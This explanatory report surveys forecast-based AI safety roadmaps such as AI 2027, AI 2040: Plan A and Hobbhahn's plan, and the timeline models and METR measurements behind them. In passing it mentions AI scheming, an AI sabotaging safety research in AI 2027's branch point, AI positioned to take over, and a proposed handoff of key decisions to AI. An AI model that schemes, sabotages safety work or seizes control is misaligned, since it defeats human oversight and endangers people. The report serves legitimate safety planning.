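# Roadmaps for AI safety built on forecasts of transformative AI: structure, assumptions and objections

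## What is a forecast-based roadmap for AI safety?

A forecast-based roadmap for AI safety is a plan that starts from an estimate of when artificial intelligence will match or surpass human experts, then works out which research and government measures must be in place before then. Most people who write these plans work at AI companies or small non-profit groups. They write for AI companies, which decide how quickly and carefully to develop AI, and for governments, which could slow the companies down.

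The main works span about four years. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky wrote a "nearcast", a plan for the case where powerful AI arrives soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Sam Bowman's checklist for AI developers followed in 2024. Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) appeared in January, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) in April, and Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) in October. The longest plan so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios covered in *First look* (2026) on 9 July 2026.

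### The terms

*Alignment* means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody can check them. *Transformative AI* is AI able to change civilisation on the scale of an industrial revolution. Writers differ on the scale of change they have in mind. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on what governments should do now, starts from the possibility of a transition at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, while Kokotajlo and colleagues predict a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution's.

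*Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that "much better" means the gap between the AI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median human. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more familiar term but less useful for planning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the term is deliberately vague and that some people think AGI is already here. Planners therefore tend to pick narrower milestones. One that is important throughout this report is the *automated coder*, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.

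A person's *timelines* are a probability distribution over the date at which such a milestone arrives. The distribution usually peaks in the next few years and has a long tail of later dates. Lifland explains the tail by predicting that growth in computing power will slow a lot in the 2030s, so AGI may take much longer if it has not arrived by then. The most likely year is therefore earlier than the median, which is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived.

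*Takeoff* is the period in which AI passes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, partly by speeding up AI research. Lifland's median estimate for the time from automated coder to superintelligence is two years, but he puts the chance that it takes ten years or more at about one in five. *Compute* means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that developers need to train and run AI models. *Lead time* is how many months or years a project is ahead of its rivals. A company with six months of lead time can use some of it for safety work and still be ahead.

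### Five parts

These plans give different advice but share five parts: a forecast, a series of capability milestones, research and governance steps attached to the milestones, conditions for continuing or stopping, and an end state after which humans no longer need the plan. Hobbhahn's short post shows all five, including the ones he found hard to fill in.

He forecast that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company with no loss of capability. The milestones before that were tasks of increasing length. In 2024 AI systems could do machine-learning engineering tasks that take a human about half an hour, and he expected them to do eight-hour tasks by 2026. He expected companies to be running between ten thousand and a million automated researchers in 2028.

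He attached two requirements to the 2027 milestone and expected catastrophe by default if either failed. By then, the developer must protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) well enough to keep very capable attackers from copying them. The first AI that greatly speeds up research must also not succeed at *scheming*, or secretly working towards goals of its own. Most of the post lists research that would help meet these requirements, such as monitoring what a model writes while it reasons.

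The main weakness of Hobbhahn's roadmap is its stopping condition. He deliberately assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing, and he imagined a company that would accept a delay of three months at most. He could say what had to be true at the milestone, but had little to offer a developer that reached it and found those conditions unmet. *AI 2040: Plan A* fills this gap with an agreement between the United States and China to keep AI below a shared ceiling, which they raise together.

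Hobbhahn's plan ends at an intermediate stage, in which developers would use the first trustworthy AI to do a hundred years of safety research in less than one, then use the results to make the next system safe. Plan A continues to a *handoff*, the point at which humans entrust AI systems with further AI development and the large decisions around it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says that AI systems people have good reason to trust would get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while humans would continue to make policy.

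### Counting back from the date

What turns a forecast into a schedule is subtraction. Take an invented case. Two governments want to limit AI training by treaty, and neither trusts the other, so they need equipment that lets each check what the other's data centres are doing. Engineers need 30 months to build it. Forecasters expect the milestone that makes the treaty urgent, say the automated coder, in 36 months. If work starts today, the slack is

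36 − 30 = 6 months.

If the governments delay the start by more than six months, they can no longer finish in time.

Suppose the forecasters now move their estimate a year earlier. The milestone is 24 months away and the equipment still takes 30 months to build, so the slack is minus six months. The project can no longer finish in time at its planned pace, even though the engineering hasn't changed. The governments can pay to build faster, settle for a cruder system, find a way to delay the milestone, or face the crisis without the equipment. If the estimate instead moves a year later, the slack grows to 18 months. That changes the plan much less, because it still makes sense to start today.

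Even this makes the plan look safer than it is, because it treats the forecast as a single date. Suppose 36 months is the median forecast, and the same forecasters see a 40% chance of the milestone within 30 months. Then a team that starts today and finishes on schedule in 30 months has a 40% chance of being too late. A planner who wants better odds has to count back from a date earlier than the median.

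Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can also give the wrong interval, because medians of skewed distributions can't generally be subtracted like single dates. Lifland's median was about 2032 for the automated coder and about 2035 for AI that beats top human experts at essentially everything. His median for the interval between them, in which a government might act, was about 1.25 years, not the three years that subtracting the dates suggests.

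In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project describes a real case close to the invented one. While drafting what became Plan A, its team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to build it, and changed their view of what deserved priority in the real world. Alexander estimates that getting such technology ready would take one to two years.

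Forecasts can move by a year or more within months. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A two-year verification project started that spring would finish about a year and a half before the old median, but only a few months before the new one.

### Predictions, recommendations and "if we have this much time"

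A prediction is a claim about what will happen and is good if it comes true, while a recommendation is a claim about what people should do and can be good advice even if everyone ignores it. A *scenario*, a detailed story of one possible future, can contain either or neither. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, GO-Science, the British government's science office, built five contrasting futures from six major uncertainties. It left British government policy out of all of them so that officials could test their own policies against each. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends a similar approach as a complement to forecasting, in which a strategy is tested in several plausible futures instead of relying on one.

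Other plans are conditional, so people can use them without knowing which scenario will occur. Greenblatt sorted his by how much political will exists and how much time that would allow. His scenarios range from strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years, to one company with a lead of a few months, and finally to a small team inside a company with little commitment to safety. Hobbhahn's three-month limit is likewise an assumption about how much delay a company would tolerate, and he would have preferred a longer one.

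The two best-known scenarios are easy to classify by their labels. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. The AI Futures Project introduced *AI 2040: Plan A* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Readers still confuse the two, and carelessness is only part of the reason.

*AI 2027* has two endings, which split at a vote on whether to slow down after a company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. Nearly everyone dies in the ending where the company races on, and people survive in the one where it slows down a little. This structure will lead readers to take away advice about how to vote, whatever the introduction says. Lifland explains that the team wrote the second ending because they wanted to see what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem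 too sure of doom. They also tried to write a version with a longer, safer slowdown, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. Lifland concedes that the published slowdown ending depends on luck, and *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

Each scenario therefore mixes forecasts with wishes. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested a way to separate them, and Lifland accepted it. In Filan's division, the team wrote the good ending of *AI 2027* by forecasting what governments would do and thinking somewhat wishfully about alignment, while in Plan A, the later scenario, they wished for good government and forecast how the alignment work would go. Even Plan A's treatment of government is partly a forecast. Alexander explains that America chooses wisely because the writers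 decided it would, while China and everyone else follow their incentives, even when that means cheating. China's consent to the deal is thus something like a prediction, and a reader can doubt that China would consent and still think the deal would be a good idea.

Putting a year in a scenario's title makes the forecast easier to misread. When AI 2027 was published, its team considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. They added this clarification to the scenario's front page in November 2025, after many people had taken the title for a deadline. When Kokotajlo gave a later estimate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the scenario from the start, responded with a post whose title declared the doomsday scenario officially postponed. The forecast was a probability distribution, not a fixed date, but the title made that misreading easy. The 2040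 in the newer title is the year to which the governments in the story delay superintelligence, rather than a forecast. Without the delay, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, which was the median of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo expects it sooner, and says the team wanted its scenarios to cover different years.

### Dates and triggers

A planner can tie a step to the calendar ("finish the verification equipment by June 2029") or to a level of capability ("secure the model weights by the time an AI can replace a top researcher"). The second type of step has a *trigger*, an observable event or capability level that sets off the response whatever the date. The great advantage of a trigger is that it sets off the response at the right time without a forecast. If progress stalls for five years, a company that has promised tighter security at a given capability level does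 not pay for it five years early.

But a trigger only works if someone can measure the capability and AI does not leap past the threshold between tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists among its assumptions that the timeline is uncertain and that capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. Plans that rely on triggers depend heavily on the second assumption.

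Triggers are also unsuitable for starting work that takes years. If equipment takes 30 months to build, even an accurate warning 12 months before it is needed comes 18 months too late. Slow projects such as verification hardware therefore need a start date based on a forecast, though the decision to use the hardware can wait for a trigger. Plan A combines forecast dates with triggers. It has a year-by-year calendar, but the capability ceiling is what holds back AI progress, and Alexander says that the final step to superintelligence comes in 2040 only "for narrative flow". He would wait until 2100 if the AI systems of the time said they needed that long to be sure the step was safe.

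### Why write a plan down

Hobbhahn wrote his post out of frustration. AI companies were saying that they might build AGI within a few years, and he could find no detailed public plan for that case. He thought the companies' safety policies were a step in the right direction but too coarse. He wanted them to publish concrete plans, without the secret details, so that governments and outside researchers could find the flaws. He also found a flaw in his own plan, which relied on AI whose reasoning humans can read. A company that refuses to pause for more than three months may also refuse to pay extra for such AI.

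*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* names four kinds of useful work (alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security) and argues that doing this work is about as much of a plan as anyone needs for now. That seems right if the projects don't depend on each other. But if a treaty requires equipment that takes two years to build, a list of projects won't show that building the equipment has to start first.

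Others have since gone further than Hobbhahn and called for one shared plan for the whole field, which people would revise as better ideas came along. One newcomer had asked roughly thirty people working on AI safety what the overall plan was and heard no common answer. Supporters of a shared plan argue that even a bad one is worth posting, because its gaps show where talent and money should go, and that nobody should reject it without offering a better one. The obvious danger is that the whole field could follow the same mistaken plan.

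The AI Futures Project argues that a roadmap should be detailed, because many proposals sound fine until someone asks what happens next. For example, few people who favour the popular proposal to "beat China to AGI" can say what the winner should do with its lead, which might be a year. Alexander adds the economist Milton Friedman's argument that big political changes happen in crises and are shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. He hopes voters will use Plan A as a minimum standard and ask whether a politician's AI policy leads to an outcome at least as good.

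The AI Futures Project admits that detailed stories about the future have drawbacks. A story can't easily include a sentence like "then, with 38% probability, the government nationalises the company", so readers can't tell the confident parts from the guesses. Writers may also become overconfident, since people tend to rate a future as more likely once they have imagined it vividly. The group advises proposing policies that would also work in many other futures.

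## Where do the dates come from, and how well have they held up?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, takes its dates from the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation it published in December 2025. Anyone can enter assumptions on the group's website and see the resulting dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group's forecasters enter their own assumptions, then adjust the results by judgement. Lifland moves the dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, as he did with the older model behind *AI 2027*. That model's date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was December 2028. Lifland's was 2030, and by August 2026 he thought his date looked better than the model's.

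### From coding to takeoff

The simulation tracks *effective compute*, the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by a factor for better methods. If researchers get the same result from half the chips, effective compute doubles for the same number of chips. The forecasters translate effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. In August 2026 they put the leading AI at 161 points, rising by about 15 points a year.

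In the first stage, AI takes over coding. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of an AI company's coding tasks, and the simulation adds human and AI agent labour into one total. More coding labour speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. The stage ends with the automated coder.

The second stage automates *research taste*, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Experiments use scarce chips, so a company with better judgement learns more from the same hardware. This stage ends with the *superhuman AI researcher*, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The two stages can overlap. Halstead cites preliminary results in which a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers, even though coding wasn't yet fully automated.

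Takeoff is the third stage. Better AI finds improvements faster, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the speed of takeoff depends on which effect is stronger. In August the forecasters added a delay they had overlooked, because a company doesn't benefit from a new method until it has trained a model with it. This made the fastest takeoffs less likely. The simulation still leaves out AI that designs and builds better chips. Halstead thinks including it would make a takeoff of five years or more quite unlikely. He also suspects that real research has steps that can't be hurried, so he imposes a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulated futures.

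Everything after the automated coder depends on when the automated coder arrives, and the forecasters have three ways of estimating that.

### Task length

The oldest method uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long human experts take to do the same tasks. An AI's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. An AI with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. The horizon has doubled repeatedly, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach the horizon an automated coder would need.

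Nobody knows what horizon that is. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's estimate was three years of human work (at 80% reliability) and Lifland's was about 125 years. The two estimates are 5.4 doublings apart, which is two and a half years at the 5.5-month doubling time they both used then.

The forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. Suppose an AI has a horizon of one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. A one-year horizon is then 11 doublings away and a 125-year horizon is 18. If every doubling takes five months, the AI reaches them after 55 and 90 months. If the first doubling takes five months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches them after about 34 and 43 months, and even an infinite horizon within 50. Economists and forecasters call such a curve *superexponential*. The date then depends much less on which horizon is required, but it also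 depends on the 10%, which is a guess. With 5% instead, the AI reaches the 125-year horizon about 18 months later.

The most technical objection to the December model concerned its superexponential curves, which a physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement called "unphysical". The group had argued that an AI which beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the trend must reach infinity at some date. The physicist replied that an AI can be superhuman with a finite horizon. A software engineer might do ten years of actual engineering in a whole career, so an AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would already surpass any human, and the trend could stay exponential. Chess programs likewise have finite ratings despite being far better than any grandmaster.

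The group replied that AI does better than humans on short tasks but gains less from extra time, so humans overtake it at some task length, which is its horizon. Once AI gains from extra time as fast as humans do, humans never overtake it and the horizon is infinite. The physicist doubted that performance keeps rising in a straight line with time, because research on AI systems shows shrinking gains and then a ceiling. The group's account gives a sensible meaning to an infinite horizon, but it doesn't establish how soon the curve starts to bend or how sharply, and the date depends on both. By August the forecasters themselves listed the dispute over the curve among the method's "huge weaknesses".

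Measuring the horizon has also become harder as AI has improved. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

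The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A steady doubling time doesn't mean that each doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Fithian points out that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

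Test tasks may also not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculated that, at 80% success, the trend implies task lengths 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google. For the original *AI 2027* curve, the ratios were above 100. If Naam is right, a forecaster who uses the METR trend must set the required horizon much higher. However, a reader of the December post pointed out that METR gives its AI systems only basic tools, and that better tools might extend what they can do. The forecasters agreed that this could justify a lower requirement, but they left it out of the model.

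### Revenue and coding uplift

Revenue is a less direct measure. The forecasters found that the leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, likes revenue because it is hard to fake. He argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that companies pay for AI when it does something useful for them. But a developer can also earn more without improving its AI, by raising its margins or moving chips from research to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected that to slow and used five to seven times a year.

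The forecasters most trust the method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They put the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder at roughly 20x to 32x, a far narrower range than the 3 to 125 years they give for task length. But uplift is very hard to measure.

The calculation is short. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the part that grows is the uplift minus one. If that part doubles at a steady rate, then

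months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2x, that an automated coder required 20x, and that the part of the uplift above 1x doubled every 5 months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, they take about 15 months, which moves the date to November 2027.

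The result is sensitive to the present uplift, as these numbers of months show (all assume that 20x is needed):

| Uplift now | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 | 31 |
| 2x | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | 13 | 9 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, and 4x was the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Counted from August, the dates in the table range from spring 2027 to spring 2030. The uplift needed makes less difference, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds only three and a half months.

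### How fast are the engineers?

The bound of 1.04x comes from an experiment that METR began in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. The estimated speedup was 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR (2026) warned in February that the result was unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these are probably the people AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered.

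Surveys have the opposite problem. When METR (2026) asked technical workers in May about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, because people do more small jobs when those jobs take less time. The same respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, for which the formula gives 29 months. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which would be a marked slowdown.

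Anthropic's surveys showed much faster growth, from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months because the survey followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. They also expected staff to overstate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

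Lifland and his colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that if staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the growth rate and doubling time are unaffected. But the exaggeration still distorts the present level, which matters just as much in the table above. The factor may also change, since enthusiasm for a tool can grow faster than its usefulness. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who both thought progress was slower than the surveys implied.

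### Twenty months of revisions

The published medians moved later once and then earlier three times.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

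In the months after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, progress was slower than some people had feared. Greenblatt had thought AI might reach eight-hour tasks by August. It did not, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

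The large shift to later dates came in December, when Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder from about 2027 to 2029. He did so mainly because the group had lowered its model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research *before* it can do all the coding. Kokotajlo told a reader that he was eager for real data on this early speed-up, because it would show whether the model was wrong.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's predictions with what had happened. They estimated that progress on measurable quantities had averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, with large differences between quantities. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted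 85%. Coding uplift was also behind, mostly because the group had since decided that its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction one uses. Growth was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph. The model was supposed to have produced that graph, but the group acknowledges that the graph contained an error. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph therefore had reason to think it was failing, even though the model was on track.

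At 65% of the scenario's speed, takeoff would start in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, which brings his forecast forward by about six months at the new doubling time. Coding agents were also selling well, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

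By August the group estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Their 80% ranges for the arrival of the automated coder were January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and task length, gave him nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement was weak evidence because one person had guessed the inputs for all three methods, and the authors admitted they might have leaned unconsciously towards the answers they expected.

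### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The data Kokotajlo wanted arrived in November. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They examined internal records on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

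METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, on which scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

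METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Much of the support for these judgements is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

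Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

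For the new dates, they extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, which gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extended the uplift reported by staff, which gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. This last result is the least trustworthy. If the model gave the observed speed-up a chance of less than 4%, its structure may be wrong, and the few runs that match the present may predict the next year poorly. They looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They had published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

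### Is AI the cause?

Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. An AI's capability depends on both training compute and the quality of methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two are equally important and only the researchers speed up, they must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas are found first, Cotra estimates that the required speedup would be about 10x after some months of fast progress. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff had reported a speedup of 12x.

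The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted this reasoning but later objected, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to a model that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

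Tadepalli also finds the reported uplift hard to believe. Under his assumptions, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast because of AI would rather fire 98% of them than give up the AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI. By the same arithmetic, this is an uplift of only 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

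That comparison is less damaging than it looks. OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, and not with having no AI at all. Its answer therefore leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was higher than 1.3x, though not by much. Still, the disagreement is enormous. Put 12x into the uplift formula, with Kokotajlo's other numbers, and an automated coder is four months away. Put in 1.3x and it is 30 months away. (Both figures are for research work in general, so they fit a formula about coding only roughly.)

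The case that Anthropic's progress has sped up is stronger than the case that AI caused it. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, by testing which curves best predicted data held back from the fit. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new kind of model can raise the pace without any AI doing research. But METR saw evidence that its critics have not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the report as the weaker, publishable part of a stronger case, and he may be right, but outsiders can't check.

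Even with faster AI research, the arrival date of superintelligence is still uncertain. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI has to master work outside AI research for which there is little data. METR's findings provide no evidence about that later delay.

### What other forecasters expected

The AI Futures Project had to move its dates earlier, and other forecasters also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within about two months a model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. In October, Todd (2026) scored a wider group in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events)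 and the general public had underestimated progress over 18 months the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen months.

METR's report led other people to change their forecasts too, though not all to the same date. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts don't independently confirm the AI Futures Project's dates, because all of them draw on the same report about one company.

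### What a planner can infer

Kokotajlo's forecasts for the automated coder can still be useful even though his median moved from about 2027 to late 2029 and back to November 2027, because all three dates lie inside the 80% range he gave in August. A planner who relied on the median would have relaxed in December 2025 and had to catch up four months later. Preparing for the whole range would have avoided the need for a new plan at each update.

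The ranges are also somewhat suspect. An event that the forecasters' model gave less than a 1 in 25 chance seems to have happened within three months. The three August ranges end in 2030, 2050 and 2070, so the forecasters agree much more on how early the automated coder could arrive than on how late.

The reason for a revision matters more than its size. The December revision moved the date later mainly because an assumption about early speed-up had changed, and the November evidence suggested that this same assumption was the mistake. Little new evidence supported the later date in December. April's revision had better support from new models and new measurements. November's rests on a real investigation, but it covered only one company, and most of the best evidence was hidden.

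Capability triggers don't remove the difficulty. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, while Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that it already has. Defensible estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so people can disagree in good faith about whether the threshold has been met.

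The forecasts also depend on a condition. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has stated its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to allow for a government slowdown, so the older medians are not strictly comparable with the newer ones. The assumption makes sense for planning, since a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what happens if it doesn't. But if a plan succeeds in slowing AI down, the forecast can no longer be tested. If the United States and China agreed on a slowdown next spring and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, that would not be evidence that the forecast had been wrong. Critics would probably say that it was, and the forecasters could not prove otherwise.

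## What do technical roadmaps tell an AI developer to do, and in what order?

In most technical roadmaps, as in Hobbhahn's, the developer first builds an AI researcher it can trust, then uses it to help make more powerful systems safe. The plans differ on what would show that the first step is complete and on what to do if the developer can't complete it in time. The earliest plan, from 2022, is about an imaginary company. By 2026, real companies were publishing deadlines, so outsiders could see which deadlines they met.

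### Plans from 2022 to 2024

Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) describes an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to make the technology safer before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. The nearcast otherwise assumes a world much like the present one.

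Magma risks causing a catastrophe if it deploys a misaligned AI, but if it holds back, a less careful company may cause one instead. Karnofsky proposes that Magma build AI that is safe enough to help with both problems. Such an AI could do alignment research, patch security holes that a hostile AI would exploit, and help governments design ways to monitor one another's AI projects.

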